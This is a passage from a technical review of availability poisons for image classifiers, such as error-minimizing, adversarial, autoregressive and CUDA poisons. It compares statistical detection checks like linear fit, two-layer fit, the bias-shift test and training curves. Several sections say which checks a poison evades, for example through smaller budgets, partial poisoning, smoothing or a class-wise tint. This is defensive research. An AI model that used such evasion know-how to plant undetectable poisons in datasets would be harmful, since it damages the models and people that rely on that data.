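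Plainly visible poisons can also fail to survive. CUDA, which blurs each class with its own filter, changes a typical CIFAR-10 colour value by about 30 steps, compared with fewer than 7 for the class-targeted adversarial poison. A ResNet-18 trained on CUDA images reached 23.25% accuracy. When Kim and Sandoval-Segura sharpened the images by random amounts and kept only the lowest 30% of DCT frequencies in each direction, accuracy rose to 78.53%. Sharpening alone gave 29.01% and filtering alone 37.48%. The low-pass filter probably removed the frequencies where the blurs differed most between classes, and the random sharpening probably obscured the remaining differences.

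## Can simple statistics detect a stealthy poison?

A simple check can usually expose a standard adversarial poison, even when no single image looks altered. In the most complete test so far, Zhu, Yu and Gao trained a small two-layer network on suspect datasets. The network fitted the adversarially poisoned data far better than clean data on all three image collections. A simpler linear classifier missed the poison on two of the three.

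The checks a defender can run depend on what data they have. Someone who scraped a dataset has only the images and their labels, while someone who also has a small set of trusted images can compare the scraped images with those. Researchers who study poisons also have the original images, so they can subtract them from the poisoned ones and examine the perturbations directly. A real defender can't do this, but the results help explain why the other checks work.

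### Outliers in a fully poisoned dataset

An outlier test gives every image a score $s_i$, such as the amount of fine grain it contains, and flags images far from the typical score:

$$z_i = \frac{|s_i - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{\mathrm{MAD}(s)},$$

where MAD is the median distance from the median. Suppose clean images score about 10, with a MAD of 2, and the poison adds 6. If one image in a hundred carries the poison, it typically has a $z$ of about 3 and stands out. If every image carries it, the median rises by 6 as well and all the $z$ values stay the same. A real poison adds more to some images than to others, but the test would then flag the images it changed most and pass the rest.

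Comparing classes may help when an owner has altered only some of them, as in the face recognition test of 2021. If all of them are altered, the defender needs a standard from outside the dataset. BRISQUE could serve as one because it scores an image's quality without the original, but its scores hardly differed between IRP's images and clean ones. Clean collections also differ in their cameras and compression, so a small shift in such a score is weak evidence of poisoning.

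### What the perturbations give away

A linear classifier only multiplies each colour value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A dataset is linearly separable if such a classifier can sort all of it into the right classes. *What Makes Your Data Unavailable To Deep Learning?* (2022), a draft of the paper that introduced LSP, tested whether perturbations are linearly separable. The researchers subtracted the original images from the poisoned images, gave each resulting perturbation the label of its image, and recorded how many a simple model could fit.

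| Training data (CIFAR-10) | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Untargeted adversarial perturbations | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Class-targeted adversarial perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Error-minimizing perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| NTGA perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The difference between the two adversarial poisons makes sense because only the class-targeted attack pushes all images of a class towards the same wrong class. The linear classifier still fitted 92.7% of the untargeted perturbations and all of the class-targeted ones when the crafting model used smooth tanh units. The result therefore doesn't depend on the usual ReLU units, which make a network piecewise linear.

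Besides being linearly separable, a poison needs a pattern that a convolutional network can still recognize after ordinary crops and flips. The draft concludes that linear separability is what makes these poisons work and offers LSP as proof that it is enough, but one of its own experiments suggests otherwise. LSP repeats each random number over a patch of pixels. When the researchers left out this step, victims that used crops and flips kept a high test accuracy, even though the noise came from the same separable source.

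Nor is linear separability necessary. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, built a synthetic poison in which each value follows from its neighbours. They fill the first two rows and columns with random numbers, then slide a 3 × 3 window across the image and compute its last value from the other eight:

$$x_t = \beta_1 x_{t-1} + \beta_2 x_{t-2} + \dots + \beta_8 x_{t-8}.$$

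The autoregressive poison gives each class its own coefficients β for each colour channel, but it starts every image from new random numbers, so no pixel has a typical value within a class. Only the relation between neighbouring pixels identifies the class, and a linear classifier can't detect that relation. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023), logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, fitted 39.58% of these perturbations, while nearly all of the other poisons' perturbations were linearly separable. A ResNet-18 trained on the autoregressive poison still reached only 11.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

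A slightly more complex model can easily detect the pattern. A filter with the weights $\beta_8, \dots, \beta_1, -1$ gives exactly zero at every position on noise from its own class, because it applies the formula that generated each value and then subtracts that value. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the weights of a three-layer convolutional network by hand so that it applies one such filter per class, takes each filter's largest response, and picks the class whose response is closest to zero. The network classified 50,000 perturbations without error and without any training.

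### Similarity within a class

Zhu, Yu and Gao also measured how similar the perturbations in a sample-wise poison are to one another. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two patterns with the same shape and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Perturbations (CIFAR-10) | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0000 | −0.0003 |
| Autoregressive | 0.0012 | −0.0001 |
| Adversarial | 0.0253 | 0.0036 |
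| Error-minimizing | 0.1232 | 0.0024 |
| NTGA | 0.7757 | 0.2317 |

These numbers indicate what a defender could find by averaging the images of a class. If $n$ perturbations have about the same size and an average similarity $c$, their mean has a relative size of

$$\frac{\|\bar\delta\|}{\|\delta\|} \approx \sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{n}}.$$

Averaging the 5,000 images in a class leaves about 16% of the adversarial perturbation, compared with 35% of the error-minimizing one and 88% of NTGA's. For the adversarial poison, what remains is a pattern of roughly one step out of 255, added to the average of the photographs themselves. That average is usually a soft blur, so filtering out the blur might reveal a fine-grained pattern, but a smooth pattern would be much harder to tell from the blur.

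The adversarial poison is therefore less like a class-wise pattern than its near-perfect separability suggests. A second measure, a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the whole distributions of perturbations between classes. It was 0.9961 for the error-minimizing poison, but only 0.0314 for the adversarial poison and 0.0353 for the autoregressive one.

### Fitting a small network to the images

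A defender without the originals has to look for the same signs in the poisoned images. Zhu, Yu and Gao train a linear classifier or a two-layer network on the suspect dataset and measure its accuracy on the training images. Simple models fit clean photographs poorly, so the researchers declare the dataset poisoned if accuracy exceeds a threshold they set at 70%. The two-layer network's hidden layer has as many units as an image has colour values. They rejected three-layer networks because these fit clean data too well.

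It may seem odd that a linear classifier can find changes of 8 steps in photographs whose colour values vary by far more. It can because it adds up evidence from every pixel. Suppose each class $k$ has a pattern $v_k$ of random +ε and −ε values. Multiplying a poisoned image by its own class pattern gives

$$\langle v_y,\; x + v_y\rangle = \langle v_y, x\rangle + d\varepsilon^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of colour values. The second term grows in proportion to $d$. The first depends on chance agreement between the photograph and the pattern, which grows only with $\sqrt{d}$. Zhu, Yu and Gao turned this argument into a theorem. With $N$ images and $C$ classes, the poisoned dataset is linearly separable with a probability of at least

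$$1 - NC\left(2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/18} + e^{-d/32}\right).$$

For CIFAR-10, this guarantee holds only for budgets of about 73/255 or more. In practice, 8/255 was enough for a linear network to fit nearly all the images.

In their second check, the bias-shifting noise test, the defender splits the suspect data in two and either adds 0.5 to every colour value in one part (on a scale from 0 to 1) or subtracts it. The defender then trains a ResNet-18 on that part and tests it on the other, unshifted part. A network trained on ordinary photographs shifted this way does badly on normal ones. But the shift doesn't change a perturbation's shape, so a network that has learned the poison still recognizes it. Accuracy above 70% again counts as a detection.

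| Dataset | Linear classifier | Two-layer network | Shift of −0.5 | Shift of +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 46.53% | 57.33% | 49.08% | 42.12% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 82.48% | 97.52% | 99.96% | 99.20% |
| CIFAR-10, error-minimizing | 99.99% | 99.77% | 97.85% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, REM | 78.49% | 99.41% | 99.10% | 99.40% |
| CIFAR-10, autoregressive | 46.96% | 96.75% | 90.96% | 99.98% |
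| CIFAR-10, CP | 47.49% | 56.87% | 81.31% | 78.28% |
| CIFAR-10, CUDA | 97.89% | 80.40% | 13.62% | 25.08% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 31.71% | 26.52% | 42.15% | 29.02% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 37.41% | 83.34% | 97.56% | 76.02% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, clean | 49.38% | 7.24% | 30.63% | 20.28% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, adversarial | 63.89% | 97.32% | 98.85% | 85.22% |

The two-layer network and both shifts detect the adversarial poison on every dataset. The linear classifier detects it only on CIFAR-10. On the other two datasets, it fits the poisoned images better than the clean ones, by 6 and 15 percentage points, but its accuracy stays below the fixed 70% bound. A defender with clean images from the same source could compare the accuracy on the two sets instead. The clean set would have to be as large as the suspect one, because a smaller set is easier to fit.

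Zhu, Yu and Gao write that the two-layer network and the negative shift detect every poison, but their appendix shows an exception for each. The two-layer network misses CP, a poison against contrastive learning. This matters little to a victim who trains with labels, who still reaches 93.44% accuracy on CP according to Liu, Backes and Zhang. The negative shift misses CUDA, whose class-specific blurring the linear classifier easily detects. Of the 30 poisoned datasets in the paper, the linear classifier misses six, the positive shift two, and the two-layer network and the negative shift one each.

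False alarms are a bigger uncertainty. The checks raised none at the 70% bound, but the researchers tried only three clean datasets. A linear classifier can fit over 90% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, another standard benchmark, so a check based on linear fit would flag MNIST as poisoned even when it is clean.

Large photographs cause a similar problem. A linear classifier can fit any labels, even random ones, if each image has more colour values than there are images and no image is an exact linear combination of the others. A 224 × 224 photograph has 150,528 colour values, more than the number of training images in a typical 100-class subset of ImageNet, so a linear classifier could reach 100% training accuracy on such a subset whether or not it is poisoned. Measuring accuracy on held-out suspect images should avoid this, because a poison's pattern carries over to them but memorized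 labels do not.

The defender also has to train the two-layer network without heavy data augmentation. With the strong crops and colour changes common in contrastive learning, it fitted 27.41% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 27.27% of those poisoned with REM.

The same researchers also tried to turn their detection method into a defence. They combined these strong augmentations with noise that a two-layer network finds hard to fit, reasoning that poisons do their damage through features a simple network can learn. Accuracy recovered to 88.01% on the error-minimizing poison and 93.51% on a synthetic poison with 16 colour patches, but only to 61.19% on the adversarial poison, far below the accuracy with adversarial training. Much of the adversarial poison's harm must therefore come from features that a simple network can't easily fit, probably the wrong-class features that a deeper network learns.

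### Smaller budgets and partial poisoning

A smaller budget makes a poison harder for the linear classifier to find, but by how much depends on the poison.

| Budget | 16 colour patches | Error-minimizing | REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 46.53% | 46.53% | 46.53% |
| 1/255 | 67.85% | 76.63% | 55.44% |
| 2/255 | 89.06% | 93.15% | 61.29% |
| 4/255 | 98.32% | 99.87% | 69.03% |
| 6/255 | 99.65% | 99.97% | 74.62% |
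| 8/255 | 99.87% | 99.99% | 78.49% |

The error-minimizing poison is still detectable at 1/255, even though it is invisible to people at that budget. REM falls below the 70% bound at 4/255. Zhu, Yu and Gao left the adversarial poison out of this experiment, but its 82.48% at 8/255 is much closer to REM's figure than to the others. Halving its budget might well keep the linear classifier from detecting it, and would reduce a class-targeted poison's damage on a ResNet-18 by only about a fifth. The two-layer network has a much wider margin at 8/255, and there are no figures for it at lower budgets.

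Poisoning a smaller share of the images also makes the poison harder to detect. This experiment tested five poisons, none of them adversarial. With 60% of the images poisoned, the shift test still gave between 73% and 79% for all five, but with 40% poisoned, only two stayed above the bound. A poisoner gains little from this, however, because partial poisoning doesn't do much harm.

### Checks with a small clean set

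A defender with even a few trustworthy images can detect any effective availability poison by training a network on the suspect data and testing it on those images. A network trained on clean CIFAR-10 data would misclassify about one image in 20, while one trained on strongly poisoned data would misclassify 18 or 19. Making the perturbation fainter or smoother doesn't help the poisoner avoid this test, because an availability poison has to lower accuracy on clean images to work.

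The check requires a full training run and doesn't identify the altered images. A gap can also appear without poisoning, for example when the clean images come from a different source. Images held back from the scraped data can't replace a clean set, because they are poisoned too.

The reverse check would suit adversarial poisons especially well. A defender who has a classifier for the same classes could run the suspect images through it and count how often it disagrees with the labels. The 250-step class-targeted poison fooled separately trained networks on most images, as the comparison with recolouring showed. A class-targeted poison should also leave a distinctive pattern, such as most images of cats being classified as frogs. There is no reason to expect such disagreement from error-minimizing poisons or class-wise random noise. A defender with an excellent classifier may not need the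 data, but a rough public one might be good enough for this check.

### Training curves

Changes in accuracy during training can also suggest that data is poisoned. When Zhu, Yu and Gao trained on an error-minimizing poison or on 16 colour patches, training accuracy rose quickly to 100%, while clean test accuracy barely rose, or rose slightly and soon fell. On clean data, training and test accuracy rose together.

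Training at a very low learning rate reveals the difference between clean and poisoned training sets. At an initial rate of 0.0001, a ResNet-18 failed to learn the clean set properly but reached 100% training accuracy on the poisoned sets. A defender could run this test on scraped data without having any clean images.

The published curves don't include an adversarial poison, which probably gives a weaker early signal because networks learn some real content before they come to rely on the poison. Across four learning rates, a ResNet-18's peak clean accuracy was 62.03% on the adversarial poison and 40.80% on the error-minimizing one. With a clean validation set, the later drop to 7.19% in the same experiment would be a clearer sign, because ordinary overfitting usually makes clean accuracy level off or fall slightly. The gap also depends on the victim's architecture, as a DenseNet-121 ended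 at 39.77%.

In a partly poisoned dataset, the difference in speed could help a defender identify individual poisoned images. With iterative filtering, the defender would train a network briefly, set aside the images it fits first, and repeat with a fresh network. This should work better against error-minimizing poisons than against adversarial ones, for the same reason as before.

Training curves don't reveal the Deferred Poisoning Attack, because accuracy stays normal on both training and clean validation data. The poison makes the trained network unusually sensitive to small disturbances in its inputs, which cause errors after deployment. It isn't an availability poison in the usual sense, because clean test accuracy stays high. A defender would have to test the network on slightly disturbed images to notice it.

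### Does smoothing make a poison easier to find?

Liu, Backes and Zhang compared four poisons and concluded that linearly separable perturbations tend to have low frequencies, while less separable ones tend to have high frequencies. If so, smoothing an adversarial poison to get it past a filter might make it easier for the linear classifier to detect.

The evidence for the link is thin, consisting of frequency spectra and t-SNE plots. t-SNE plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions, keeping close neighbours together, but groups that overlap in these plots can still be separable in the original 3,072 dimensions. Liu, Backes and Zhang describe the class-targeted adversarial poison as not linearly separable, but the linear classifier in the LSP draft fitted 100% of that poison's perturbations. Class-wise random noise is also grainy, and a linear classifier fitted every CIFAR-10 image that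 carried it.

A linear classifier has no built-in preference for slow waves. Let $T$ be the DCT, scaled so that it preserves lengths. Then

$$w^{\top}x = (Tw)^{\top}(Tx),$$

so any weighting of pixels is also a weighting of frequencies, and the classifier can use whichever frequencies are most informative. Photographs have most of their variation in the low ones. Two neighbouring pixels of sky may differ by only a step or two, so grain of ±8 stands out when the classifier subtracts one from the other. A soft shading of the same strength barely changes that difference, and has to compete with natural changes in lighting.

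Smoothing should therefore make a poison harder to find for a defender who has only the poisoned images. Zhu, Yu and Gao's results with colour patches tend to support this. At 8/255, the linear classifier fitted 97.15% of the images with 4 patches, 99.87% with 16 and 100% with 64. Their theorem for patches replaces the number of colour values $d$ with the number of patches, so its guarantee also weakens as the pattern gets coarser, and for 16 patches it gives no guarantee at any budget.

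Four patches are still very easy to detect, perhaps because the classifier can use the local differences at their sharp borders. Patterns built from a few cosine waves would be a better test because they have no such borders. Smoothing might make a poison harder to detect by removing local differences, but it could also make a sample-wise adversarial poison easier to detect if it makes the perturbations within a class more alike. Running the linear check on class-targeted poisons restricted to different DCT blocks would show which effect is larger.

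### Do poisons make networks more linear?

In their 2026 work on perturbation-induced linearization (PIL), Liu, Chen and Zhang describe a poison that gives the victim model a linear relation between perturbation and label to learn. They suggest that unlearnable examples share a common mechanism: other poisons, including adversarial ones, also push a deep network to behave more like a linear model, which can't represent what a picture shows.

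They use vulnerability to FGSM, a single-step attack, as a proxy for linearity. FGSM relies on a linear approximation, which works best when the function is nearly linear, so a more linear network should lose more accuracy. They trained one ResNet-18 on a half-poisoned CIFAR-10 and another on clean images only, then compared how much accuracy each lost under attack. The table shows how much more accuracy the network trained on poisoned data lost, in percentage points.

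| FGSM step | Class-targeted adversarial | SEP, adversarial | Error-minimizing | PIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 25.44 | 9.60 | 13.37 | 16.40 |
| 2/255 | 24.51 | 11.48 | 13.95 | 18.14 |
| 4/255 | 13.24 | 7.94 | 9.08 | 14.22 |
| 8/255 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 4.65 | 9.80 |

All eight poisons tested increased the loss at every step size. The class-targeted adversarial poison had the largest effect at small step sizes. The differences shrank at 8/255, partly because the attack left even the network trained on clean images with little accuracy.

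The results are solid evidence that poisoned networks are more fragile, but weaker evidence that they are more linear. A network that relies on patterns of a few steps will be easy to upset by changing those patterns, even if its response is highly nonlinear. This explanation fits the adversarial poison especially well, because that poison teaches the victim network to use faint features. Liu, Chen and Zhang also report that PIL generally enlarges the singular values of the network's Jacobian, but these measure how strongly its outputs respond to small changes in the input, which is again sensitivity. Measuring how quickly the gradient changes between nearby images would test linearity more directly.

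Fragility would make a poor detector in any case. The defender would need clean test images, plus a network trained on comparable clean data to establish how large an accuracy loss is normal. When PIL poisoned 10% of the training images, a 1/255 attack lowered accuracy by 30.4 points, only slightly more than the 29.0 points for the network trained on clean data.

### Stealthier adversarial poisons

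Zhu, Yu and Gao tested their detectors on an adversarial poison at only one budget, 8/255, and with no limit on its frequencies or perceptual distance. The linear test in the LSP draft and the FGSM comparison also used this standard version. None of these studies shows how well the checks work on adversarial poisons with a smaller budget, an LPIPS limit or a smooth pattern.

Some fainter adversarial poisons still do harm. In their work on autoregressive poisons, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made an adversarial poison for CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean norm of 0.5, a typical change of 2.3 steps. A ResNet-18 trained on it reached 25.04% accuracy. The paper swaps the results of its adversarial and error-minimizing poisons between two tables, so the true figure may be 48.07%. They didn't try to detect the poison. Judging by REM's results at low budgets, a linear classifier would probably miss it,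 and the two-layer network is the obvious next check.

The shift test might miss DUNE's class-wise tint, which shows only in the absolute levels of red, green and blue. The test moves those levels by half the brightness range, far more than any discreet tint, so a network trained on the shifted images might no longer recognize the tint in normal ones. The poisoned data would then pass as clean. The test should easily find DUNE's pixel perturbation, but a poisoner who used the tint alone might escape it. Comparing each class's average colour with that of clean images would be a better check, provided the classes don't naturally differ in colour, as frogs and ships do.
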